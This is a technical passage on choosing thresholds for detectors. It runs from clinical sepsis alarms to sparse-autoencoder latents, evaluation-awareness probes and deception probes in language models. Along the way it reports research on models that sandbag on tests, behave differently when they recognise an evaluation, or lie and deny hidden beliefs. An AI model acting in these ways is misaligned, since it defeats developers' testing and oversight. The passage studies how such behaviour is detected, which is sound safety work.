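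Counting by stay or by individual prediction can also change the AUROC. In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the revised model, without retraining it, on 31,951 stays near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5% when counted by stay, but 0.62 and 4% when counted by prediction. For patients who developed sepsis, the count by stay used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, so it ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay.

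Dutta and colleagues found a much higher AUROC of 0.84 for individual predictions, also with an eight-hour window. Retraining may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results. Most sepsis begins early, so a score that is higher for all patients in the first hours has a higher AUROC when all hours are pooled, but not when patients are compared at the same hour.

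Many hospitals mute a patient's alarms for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC for individual predictions fell to 0.53, because early false alarms silenced later alarms closer to the onset of sepsis. This measure may be too harsh, since an early alarm could still lead a doctor to watch the patient more closely.

### How false alarms affect the response

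An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. If staff respond in time to a share r of the true alarms, then

effective TPR = TPR × r

Lowering the threshold raises the TPR, but if the extra false alarms reduce r, the share of true alarms that staff respond to, the effective TPR (TPR × r) may fall. Suppose a strict threshold has a TPR of 60% and staff respond to 90% of true alarms, for an effective TPR of 54%. A laxer threshold with a TPR of 80% is better only if staff respond to more than 67.5% of true alarms. If they responded to 50%, the effective TPR would be 40%.

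Those response rates are invented, and real ones are harder to find than counts of false alarms. A doctor told CAP Today that staff at his hospital responded to "probably" 50 to 60% of sepsis alerts within 30 minutes. He attributed some of the shortfall to staff turnover at a teaching hospital. Without a comparison at a lower firing rate, there is no way to tell from this figure how much false alarms contributed.

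Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitised to alarms, had contributed. The explanation is plausible, but one death cannot show how quickly responses decline as alarms increase.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that the field lacks evidence for the exact relationship between the number of alarms and alarm fatigue, and that researchers disagree about how to measure fatigue. A survey of 70 German nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The sample was small, and days worked are only a rough guide to the number of alarms heard,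 so the result is weak evidence against the idea that fatigue rises with the number of alarms.

If false alarms do reduce responses, they probably also reduce responses to other detectors' alarms, because nurses hear all the alarms together. In San Francisco, two thirds of the ventricular fibrillation alarms were true, but those 107 true alarms were among 381,560 audible ones, and staff could easily have responded to them less as a result. The harm assigned to a false alarm in the slope rule should then include any loss of response to other alarms. A hospital cannot see that loss if it tests each detector separately.

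## Sparse autoencoder features: from token firing to prompt firing

At Michigan, the original sepsis model had a PPV of 12% or 0.9%, depending on how one counted its alarms. The unit of counting matters at least as much for detectors built from a language model's internal activations, because they score each token (a word or part of a word), while users usually want one answer for a whole prompt.

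A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token by a long list of numbers, the activations. A single number in the list is hard to interpret because it tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list using a much larger set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active on any one token. For a token with activations x, the value of a latent is

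σ(w · x + b)

where w is the latent's direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds x from the active latents. Training adjusts the network until the rebuilt list is close to the original with few latents active, and nobody specifies which concepts the latents should represent.

Latents are labeled afterwards, typically by collecting the texts on which a latent has its highest values and having a person or another language model describe what they have in common. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes an experiment that raised and lowered a latent of Llama 3.3 70B, labeled "Acts of deception and dishonesty", to change what the model wrote. Someone could easily go on to use the latent as a detector and count any activity on a prompt as a sign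 of deception. Anthropic researchers who found latents for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet warned on the Transformer Circuits Thread that knowing about lies differs from telling them. A news report about fraud is therefore a hard negative for such a latent.

### A threshold that comes from training

In most of this literature, a latent "fires" when its value is above zero. The activation function σ determines which values become zero, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) compares several choices of σ. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the constant b acts as the threshold. JumpReLU also sets positive values below a cut-off to zero. TopK keeps only the k largest latents on each token, so the same value may count as firing on one token and not on another, depending on the values of the other latents.

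With all three, the threshold is a compromise between reconstructing the activations accurately and keeping few latents active. Nobody has compared missed deceptions with false alarms at that threshold, and there is no reason to expect it to suit a detector.

### From tokens to prompts

Suppose a latent is active on a share p of tokens, and a prompt counts as flagged if the latent fires on any of its n tokens. If tokens are independent, the latent stays silent on all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so

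share of prompts flagged = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of tokens active | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Flagging only 1% of 1,000-token prompts requires a per-token firing probability p of about 1 in 100,000, and prompts in deployed systems can be much longer.

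Tokens in real text depend on one another. If a latent fires in runs that last r tokens on average, and each token's state depends only on the one before, an inactive token is followed by an active one with probability a = p / (r × (1 − p)). The flagged share is then 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − a)^(n − 1). With p at 10% and runs of 20 tokens, the latent flags 48% of 100-token prompts, where independent tokens would give nearly all. At 1,000 tokens it still flags 99.7%. Dependence can also raise the share. A latent that fires only on the first token of every 100-token prompt is active on 1% of tokens and flags every prompt, where the independent formula gives 63%.

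Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had to allow for this inflation in *Many Are My Names*. They looked for latents that fire consistently when a model speaks as itself or in a role. For most token positions, they kept latents that were active in at least 40% of samples. The words "you" and "I" can occur several times in a sample, so for these they counted a latent as active if it fired on any occurrence, and raised the cut-off to 60%. If occurrences are independent, a 40% firing rate per token becomes 64% for two occurrences and 78% for three, so the 60% cut-off is about right for samples with two.

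### Maximum, mean and windowed scores

Flagging a prompt when a latent fires on any token is equivalent to scoring the prompt by its highest activation and setting the threshold at zero. This can discard information that the latent carries. Suppose the latent fires on 10% of tokens in deceptive text and 5% in honest text. Over 100 independent tokens, the any-token rule flags 99.997% of deceptive prompts and 99.4% of honest ones, for a Youden's J of 0.006. Requiring at least eight active tokens instead flags 79% of deceptive prompts and 13% of honest ones, which raises J to 0.67.

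Counting active tokens or averaging the latent's values works well when the signal runs through the whole text, but both methods dilute a brief lie. Suppose the latent fires on 5% of ordinary tokens and on half the tokens of a 20-token lie inside a 1,000-token answer. An honest answer has about 50 active tokens and a dishonest one about 59. Because these counts vary between answers, the best J is just under 0.5. A windowed score instead uses the highest count of active tokens in any 20-token stretch. With a threshold of eight, it catches at least 87% of the lies with an FPR below 0.3%.

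The window has to match the length of the property being detected. Longer prompts contain more windows, so the threshold still has to rise with prompt length, but more slowly. The maximum suits properties that may appear on a single token. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the maximum to describe whole documents and suggests that it can preserve very specific properties that an ordinary summary loses.

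There is little direct evidence on which score works best for SAE latents. In the Transformer Circuits Thread post *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers*, Anthropic researchers trained classifiers on the latents' values. Classifiers that used each latent's maximum value over the text did about as well on artificial test data as those trained on the raw activations, or slightly better. The researchers ask readers to treat the results like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting.

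### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to produce latents that are rarely active, but some latents fire frequently. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and ask whether such latents are accidents of training.

They took an SAE for Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B and found the part of the activations that its dense latents represent. After setting that part to zero, they trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned almost no dense latents. The new SAE still learned dense latents when they instead removed the part represented by an equal number of sparser ones. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. The density therefore seems to come from the language model itself.

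Gao and colleagues had earlier suspected that a fault in training produced some of these latents. Among the ten densest latents in their SAEs for GPT-2 small, they often found pairs with nearly opposite directions, and the less dense member of each pair seemed to have no meaning. They conjectured that it merely cancels stray activity in the other, a symptom of "optimization failure". Sun and colleagues found that the densest latents typically form such pairs. They think the SAE uses two latents to represent one line, because a latent cannot be negative and so can cover only one direction. In some pairs the active member switches when the topic of the text changes, which mere cancellation would not easily explain. The retraining experiment is less decisive here, since it shows that the activations contain the line but not that both latents are useful.

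Sun and colleagues identify six kinds of dense latent.

| Kind | What its activity follows |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | The main idea of the current passage, which differs from text to text |
| Nullspace | Parts of the activations with little direct effect on the next token; some regulate how uncertain the model's prediction is |
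| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most |

These kinds cover less than half of the dense latents, and Sun and colleagues think some of the others may be noisy mixtures of sparser features. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) suggests that some dense latents may simply track the overall size of the activations. Several that seemed to distinguish kinds of statement correlated with that size, at up to 0.91.

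A dense latent can thus be meaningful but useless for detecting what its label describes. Context-binding latents are the most likely to mislead in this way. Sun and colleagues increased their activation while the model generated text, then had another model judge which member of the pair the output resembled. The judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when given examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts, so a label written from one collection of texts may not apply to another.

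Density also depends on the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens in one language and much less often in others. A latent that correctly detects French should fire on nearly every document in a French collection.

### A latent active on 74% of inputs

Can a latent that fires on most inputs help to tell them apart? Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested 512 latents of the small model Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. For each latent he generated a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same correlations to the other latents but no link of its own to the labels. He then fitted one model to predict the labels from both the latents and the knockoffs. A latent's score is the size of its weight minus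 the size of its knockoff's weight, and a high score suggests that the latent carries information about sentiment.

The method selected 129 latents, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. The highest-scoring latent, at 1.553, was active on 74% of inputs. Seven of the top ten were active on more than half of inputs, though the third-ranked was active on only 5%. So frequent firing does not show that a latent is uninformative.

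The evidence is limited because the knockoffs assume that latent values follow a bell curve, which fits poorly when many values are exactly zero, and because the size of a weight depends partly on the latent's scale. The analysis also used how strongly the latent fired, not just whether it fired. If half the reviews are positive, a yes-or-no detector that fires on 74% of inputs can have a J of at most 0.52, and the latent's actual J at a threshold of zero could be far lower.

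### Why labels fail at zero

A label based on a latent's strongest examples describes how the latent behaves at a high threshold. Gao and colleagues found a latent whose highest values fall on repetitive text, such as series of dates or chapter numbers. It is active on about 20% of tokens, and a random sample of those tokens looks unrelated to repetition.

Another of their latents has a value of about 14.7 on the first token of a text and much smaller values, which they attribute to interference, on later tokens. Their texts were 64 tokens long, so first tokens made up 1.6% of all tokens, but the latent was active on about 30% of them all. By the bound PPV ≤ p / f, at most about 5% of its firings can be first tokens. A threshold of 14 would remove nearly all the false alarms. Someone who saw only the firing rate could easily have dismissed the latent as noise.

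Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well on an automated test that mainly measures how much of the latent's activity a label covers, but a detector for "stop" built on this latent would miss most instances of "stop". Lowering the threshold is unlikely to help, because the latent represents something narrower than "stop".

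*The Secret Agenda* (2025) seems to have run into this problem. In transcripts of a game in which models lied, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly did not fire. Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. This is weak evidence that it detects lying unless it also did not fire on honest transcripts.

### Measuring latents against known features

Nobody knows which features are present on a given token in a real language model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoid this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 features that they defined themselves. The features differ in frequency, overlap in direction, and form hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" under "dog". They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, where each sample stands in for one token's activations. They then matched each latent to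 the feature with the closest direction and treated it as a detector for that feature that fires whenever the latent's value is above zero.

The best type of SAE had an average F1 of about 0.88, while simple supervised classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.974, with a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 96.8%. SAEs with more active latents per sample had higher recall and lower precision, the same effect as lowering the threshold. When feature strengths varied more, F1 fell for every type of SAE, because weak firings were hard to distinguish from noise.

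An F1 of 0.88 on single samples can still mean frequent false positives over a long prompt. If precision and recall are both 88% and the feature is present on 1% of tokens, the FPR is about 0.12% per token. Over 1,000 independent tokens without the feature, the latent would fire at least once about 70% of the time. The supervised classifiers would do so about 18% of the time.

Results on real models could well be worse, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the data so that every feature is a linear direction, which is the assumption behind SAEs. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test. They also had to guess how many features there are and how strongly the features correlate. The ranking of SAE types and the trade-off between precision and recall match earlier findings on language models, so these results seem more trustworthy than the exact F1 scores.

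### Setting the threshold from two distributions

To turn a latent into a detector, one should start with labelled prompts from the target population, including hard negatives, and give each prompt a single score. It is better to use the latent's value before σ sets low values to zero, since those values may still rank the inputs. The next step is to plot the score distributions of cases and non-cases, with separate plots for short and long prompts. If the two distributions differ but zero lies below nearly all of both, only the threshold needs to change.

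Gao and colleagues fit a logistic curve to each latent's value z before the cut-off, to check whether their SAEs contained known features. The same curve can supply a threshold. If the fitted log-odds of a true case are k × z + c, with k positive, and the slope rule says to act above a probability q, the threshold is

z = (ln(q / (1 − q)) − c) / k

If cases are rarer in the target population than in the labelled set, c has to fall by the difference in log-odds between the two base rates.

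Choosing the latent on the same prompts is risky because an SAE has so many latents. With eight cases and eight non-cases, a random score has a 1 in 12,870 chance of ranking every case above every non-case. Among 16,384 latents with independent random scores, about one would do so by luck. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* reports a latent that fired on 9% of paradoxes and on no other kind of statement, but it used the same 85 examples to select its latents and to display them, and it describes them only as candidates. Both the latent and the threshold need a check on fresh prompts.

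If no single latent separates the classes, a classifier can combine many of them, but for deception this may work no better than a classifier trained on the ordinary activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two kinds of classifier in the larger model Gemma-2-27B, and those using SAE latents did equally well or slightly worse on most datasets.

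## Evaluation-awareness probes: a threshold carried to other prompt sets

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations directly as input, without a sparse autoencoder. Several groups have built probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Developers test models to predict how the models will behave after release. The prediction fails if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, or if it deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous skills (called sandbagging).

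Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests to it that it is. A probe avoids this problem because it uses the activations that the prompt produces anyway. It still needs a threshold, and the prompts used to set and check that threshold largely determine what the results mean.

### From 203 questions to a threshold

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from Meta. Their main probe came from 203 direct questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation, with the options yes and no. They ran each question with either answer filled in and recorded the activations at the answer. The probe's direction v is the difference between the average activations for the two answers, scaled to length 1. To score a new prompt of n tokens with activations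 x₁ to xₙ, they averaged over all the tokens:

score = (v · x₁ + … + v · xₙ) / n

They repeated this at every layer and with other training questions, which gave 480 probes. They chose among them using 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), some typical of tests and some of deployment. The main probe did best at layer 23, with an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction had an AUROC of 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The probe therefore measures more than length or punctuation, but these are crude baselines. A classifier that recognised multiple-choice layouts and maths problems might have come much closer to the probe's score.

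Nguyen and colleagues then chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J on SAD and used it for every other dataset. Youden's J ignores how rare tests are in ordinary use. If the scores of test and deployment prompts are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.816 implies a maximum J of about 0.48. At that threshold, the probe would flag about 74% of test prompts (the TPR) and 26% of deployment prompts (the FPR), even on SAD itself.

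At this threshold, most prompts from four sets of deception tests counted as test-like.

| Set | Prompts | Content | Share called test-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading | 1,494 | An automated trader has used inside information and must report to its boss | 100% |
| Sandbagging | 1,000 | The model must hide certain skills, then gets a question | 94.2% |
| Roleplaying | 371 | A short scenario gives the model a motive to lie | 80.6% |
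| AI Liar | 270 | A brief scenario rewards the model for lying | 37.0% |

### What the percentages could mean

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that current deception tests may already look artificial to the model. If so, a model that passes them might behave differently with real users. But the probe could be responding to something else these prompts share, such as layout, length or the way they set up a scenario.

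Some of their observations fit this rival explanation. Prompts on the test side of the threshold often contained more structured or formatted elements. Deployment prompts that resembled benchmark maths, such as a request to find the three least common values in a list, also fell on that side. In two of the deception sets, conversations in which the model had deceived someone tended to score as more test-like than honest ones, although both kinds came from tests. The deceptive conversations may have looked more staged, or the probe may have been detecting the deception itself.

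Every prompt in the four sets comes from a test, so the percentages are true positive rates and can't settle the question. A detector that fired on everything would have scored 100% on all four sets. The 37% on AI Liar shows that this probe doesn't always fire. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the AI Liar prompts are concise and resemble real situations, but conciseness alone could explain the low figure if the probe responds to length or layout.

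The comparison set was Alpaca, 1,000 short instructions such as a request for a ten-line poem. The probe clearly separated Alpaca from most of the deception sets, as expected under either explanation, because Alpaca prompts aren't deception tests and also lack the long set-ups and the motives to lie. This makes them as poor a control as the orthopaedic patients in the earlier example of a test for throat infections. The probe's wider validation included 500 real queries from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, but a query such as a request for a travel article is little closer to an insider-trading transcript than an Alpaca prompt is.

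Better non-cases would resemble the tests in everything except their origin. For Roleplaying, these could be real users' requests to act out a scene in which someone has a reason to lie. If the probe flagged 80% of those requests too, J would be about zero on this comparison. If it flagged 10%, the view that the tests look artificial would be much more convincing. A hundred such requests would easily be enough to tell the two results apart.

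Even the 100% for Insider Trading could come from a weak signal, because averaging over tokens removes much of the variation between prompts. If token scores were independent and lay, on average, only a tenth of a standard deviation on the test side of the threshold, the probe would flag 62% of 10-token prompts, 84% of 100-token prompts and 99.9% of 1,000-token prompts. All 1,494 Insider Trading prompts also describe essentially the same scenario, so they provide much less evidence than 1,494 unrelated prompts would.

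### Does the score reflect what the model recognises?

Researchers can tell from a prompt's source whether it came from a test, but they have no gold standard for whether the model recognised it as one. They therefore look for indirect evidence, for instance by adding the probe's direction to the activations and seeing what changes.

Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to sandbag on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while a sentence telling the model it was now in deployment recovered 83%. They suggest that the model doesn't use this representation when it sandbags on these questions. Alternatively, the probe may not capture the representation the model uses.

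In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a similar probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a real user or an evaluator. In each of six models, the probe at the best layer separated honesty-benchmark prompts from WildChat prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But the correlation between the probe's score and whether a model mentioned being tested never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models at least one random direction correlated more strongly. Adding the probe's direction made three of four models mention testing more often, so the direction probably has some connection with evaluation.

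Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the honesty prompts and the WildChat prompts differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the probe is unlikely to track such surface features because it was trained on matched pairs. The pairs do prevent the probe from learning those differences in training. However, the learned direction can still respond to topic or length in other prompts, and testing for that requires matched prompts in the test set as well.

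### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated whether a prompt is an evaluation from how it is formatted. Benchmark questions typically have a rigid format, such as four answer options, while people write to chatbots more freely. A probe trained on benchmark questions and chats can therefore succeed by recognising the format alone.

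Devbunova assembled four groups of prompts. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from standard benchmarks. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. The deployment prompts in benchmark format were ShareGPT messages that the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as multiple-choice questions or maths problems. The casual evaluation prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue.

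The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual ShareGPT messages, which Devbunova matched for length. A second probe was trained on all four groups. The table shows the share of each group that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Probe | Benchmark format, evaluation | Casual, evaluation | Casual, deployment | Benchmark format, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
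| Trained on all four groups | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe sorted the prompts almost entirely by format. Its FPR was 0% on casual prompts and 94.5% on benchmark-format ones, and it missed every casual evaluation prompt. Rewriting ShareGPT messages in formal, academic language had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone. The results were nearly the same at every reported layer.

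Students paste multiple-choice homework into chatbots, so a probe that runs on real traffic has to classify those messages correctly. This holds even though a chat message recast as a four-option question is artificial, and a model that took it for a test would not be far wrong.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on the same four groups by asking them directly. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, close to chance, so format also distorts models' own answers.

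Nayan and colleagues also report that probes trained on the original SAD prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten ones, even when Gemma's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that the internal signal the probes detect does not depend on format. That conclusion may be too strong, because a rewritten prompt keeps its subject matter, which can reveal its source.

### Why this is not a direct replication

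Devbunova's experiment differed from Nguyen and colleagues' in several ways. It used a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and different datasets. The probe was a logistic regression instead of a difference of averages, and it read only the last token instead of averaging over the whole prompt.

The most important difference is that Nguyen and colleagues trained their main probe by comparing two answers to the same question, so it could not have learned to separate benchmark layouts from chats as Devbunova's standard probe did. Format could still affect its scores on other prompts, and the misclassified maths questions suggest that it did. But the 94.5% figure is not an estimate of how often their probe would misfire.

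Format also can't explain all of their results. Many Sandbagging prompts contain multiple-choice questions, which might account for the 94.2%, but the Roleplaying prompts are mostly plain prose and the probe still flagged 80.6% of them. If something other than evaluation triggered those flags, it was more likely the invented scenario than the format.

### The effect on the PPV

Suppose 1% of a service's traffic consists of benchmark questions and 10% of its deployment prompts have a benchmark format. Out of 10,000 prompts, the standard probe would flag 99 of the 100 evaluation prompts and 936 of the 990 deployment prompts in benchmark format. Only 99 of the 1,035 alarms would be true, a PPV of about 10%, even though the FPR on casual prompts was 0%.

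In general, if a share s of deployment prompts has benchmark format,

FPR = s × FPR on benchmark-format prompts + (1 − s) × FPR on casual prompts

| Benchmark format among deployment prompts | FPR, standard probe | PPV, standard probe | FPR, retrained probe | PPV, retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 51% | 0.07% | 93% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 10% | 0.7% | 58% |
| 30% | 28% | 3% | 2.2% | 32% |

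The base rate of evaluation is 1% in every row, so the fall in each probe's PPV comes entirely from spectrum shift.

### Retraining instead of moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold would not fix the standard probe. At the current threshold, it flagged none of the casual evaluation prompts but 94.5% of the deployment prompts in benchmark format. Any threshold low enough to catch even one casual evaluation prompt would therefore flag at least 94.5% of those deployment prompts.

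A higher threshold would help only if genuine benchmark questions tended to score above the rewritten messages. At the existing threshold, the probe flags 98.8% of the benchmark questions and 94.5% of the rewritten messages, a J of 0.04. If it ranks prompts no better than chance within each format, its AUROC over four groups of equal size is about 0.51. On benchmark questions and casual chats alone, the AUROC would be nearly 1. Of the three explanations for constant firing, the best fit here is that the scores carry no information about whether a prompt is an evaluation when its format doesn't reveal this.

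Using a separate threshold for each of the two formats, like the age-adjusted cut-offs for D-dimer, might not work either. Software can easily detect a multiple-choice layout and apply the matching threshold, but that helps only if the scores rank prompts correctly within that layout.

Retraining changes what the probe learns. Imagine that its score is

a × format + b × context

where format is 1 for a benchmark layout and 0 for a casual one, and context is 1 for evaluation and 0 for deployment. In the standard training data the two always agree, so only the sum a + b matters, and a probe with b = 0 fits the data perfectly. With all four groups in equal numbers, any weight on format raises the scores of as many non-cases as cases. Training then has a reason to put the weight on context, provided that the activations contain information about it.

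The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% is impressive, but the retrained probe may have learned to recognise where some prompts came from rather than whether they were evaluations. Its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts. In those groups, all the deployment prompts in benchmark format were DeepSeek rewrites, and all the casual evaluation prompts came from MuTual.

Its results on safety benchmarks make this more plausible. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models comply with harmful requests. Both probes classified 0% of them as evaluation, so the TPR was zero, since these prompts do come from tests. Retraining fixed the false alarms on one kind of non-evaluation prompt but did not enable the probe to detect this kind of test.

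*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) avoids the format problem in another way. Its trained probes learn from sentences in a model's own reasoning. The positive examples are the first sentences in which the model mentions being evaluated, and the negative examples are sentences of similar length and format from reasoning that never mentions evaluation. The labels therefore depend on what the model wrote rather than where the prompt came from, but they cannot cover cases in which a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

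### Real deployment transcripts

Matched prompts show what a detector responds to, but its FPR in deployment depends on the traffic it receives. Two projects involving the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have used real transcripts as non-cases. Both used language models to judge the transcripts instead of probing activations, so they do not test Nguyen and colleagues' probe, but the problem of finding suitable non-cases is the same.

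Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, started with their institute's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A language model summarised the task in each session. The researchers then gave those tasks to models in a simulated environment, where another model played the user and produced the tool-call results. The real and simulated sessions therefore had similar tasks but different environments.

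When shown one session of each kind and asked which was the evaluation, most models did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which is comparable to an AUROC of 0.62. But all the models could distinguish real sessions from scenarios designed to give them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes of those scenarios.

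The matched tasks help explain the difference. If Souly and colleagues had compared only the sabotage scenarios with ordinary sessions, the simulation might have seemed unconvincing. The near-chance result suggests that the models were mainly recognising unusual tasks. A real user who assigned such a task might arouse the same suspicion, which would be a false positive for an evaluation detector.

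The real sessions all came from one institute and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judge saw simulated sessions that it had produced itself. This may matter, because *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that judgements depend on which model wrote a transcript. Six models judged real coding sessions from each of the same six. The model that wrote the session explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, although every session came from deployment. Judges from every company rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like deployment. A single threshold would therefore have a different FPR for each model's traffic.

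The users' requests do not seem to be the main cause of the differences, which shrank when the judges wrote their own replies to the same opening requests. The requests originally sent to Opus 4.5 now looked the most like tests. Li and colleagues recommend using deployment transcripts from the judge's own model family.

The full benchmark has 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts. The deployment transcripts include some hard negatives, such as maths and reasoning questions from real users. They also include 20 prompts from people trying to make a model misbehave, which could just as well count as tests. Across 12 judges, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

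Even an AUROC of 0.89 would probably be too low for monitoring traffic in which evaluations are rare. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the evaluation transcripts would also flag about 4% of the deployment transcripts. At a base rate of 1%, about 11% of the flagged transcripts would be evaluations.

Li and colleagues warn that their public transcripts are unlikely to match any provider's traffic, so the FPR could be quite different in deployment. A provider could estimate it without labels. If 1% of the provider's traffic is evaluation, the probe's firing rate on a random sample of all its traffic differs from the FPR by at most one percentage point, apart from sampling error.

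## Deception probes: thresholds fixed by a false positive rate on control prompts

A provider can estimate a probe's false positive rate from its own traffic, but most researchers have no traffic to use. Researchers building deception probes usually score a control set of ordinary prompts instead, and set the threshold so that the probe fires on a small fixed share of them, often 1%. This limits false alarms directly, whereas maximizing Youden's J does not.

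### Setting the threshold on controls

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a typical example, the Apollo probe, in 2025. A language model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person and then processes simple factual statements. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The training data leave out the end of each statement, so the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true. To score a new answer, the probe averages its scores over the answer's tokens.

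In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used this probe to score a model's answers to Alpaca prompts, the short everyday instructions that also served as controls for the evaluation-awareness probe. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores, so that 1% of the control answers counted as lies, and then measured how many real lies scored above it.

The FPR in use will be 1% only if honest answers in the target population score like answers to Alpaca prompts, and some clearly do not. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that an Apollo-type probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. If 5% of honest traffic were fiction, and the probe fired on 40% of it and on 1% of the rest, the overall FPR would be about 3%.

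The percentile must also come from the same kind of score that the detector uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which took the 99th percentile of individual token scores instead of each answer's average score. Correcting the threshold lowered the TPR on the Roleplaying test set from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold was too lax, although token scores usually vary more than averages and so should have made it too strict. Perhaps the highest-scoring control answers were short and contributed few tokens.

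A probe with weak scores can look useless even when its threshold is correct. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and tested the Apollo probe on their denials. The AUROC was 0.75, but the median balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and specificity, was 0.52. Since balanced accuracy equals (1 + J) / 2, that is a J of 0.04. A strict threshold should give about this result with scores this weak, so the threshold need not be misplaced. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a true FPR of 1% catches about 9% of the lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. Under the same assumption, the highest possible balanced accuracy is 0.68, at an FPR of 32%.

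Another of their probes, which reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?", had the same AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Its threshold was also set to flag 1% of Alpaca answers. Either it catches far more lies at a low FPR or its FPR on these models is well above 1%, and balanced accuracy alone can't show which.

### A stricter threshold with a lower PPV

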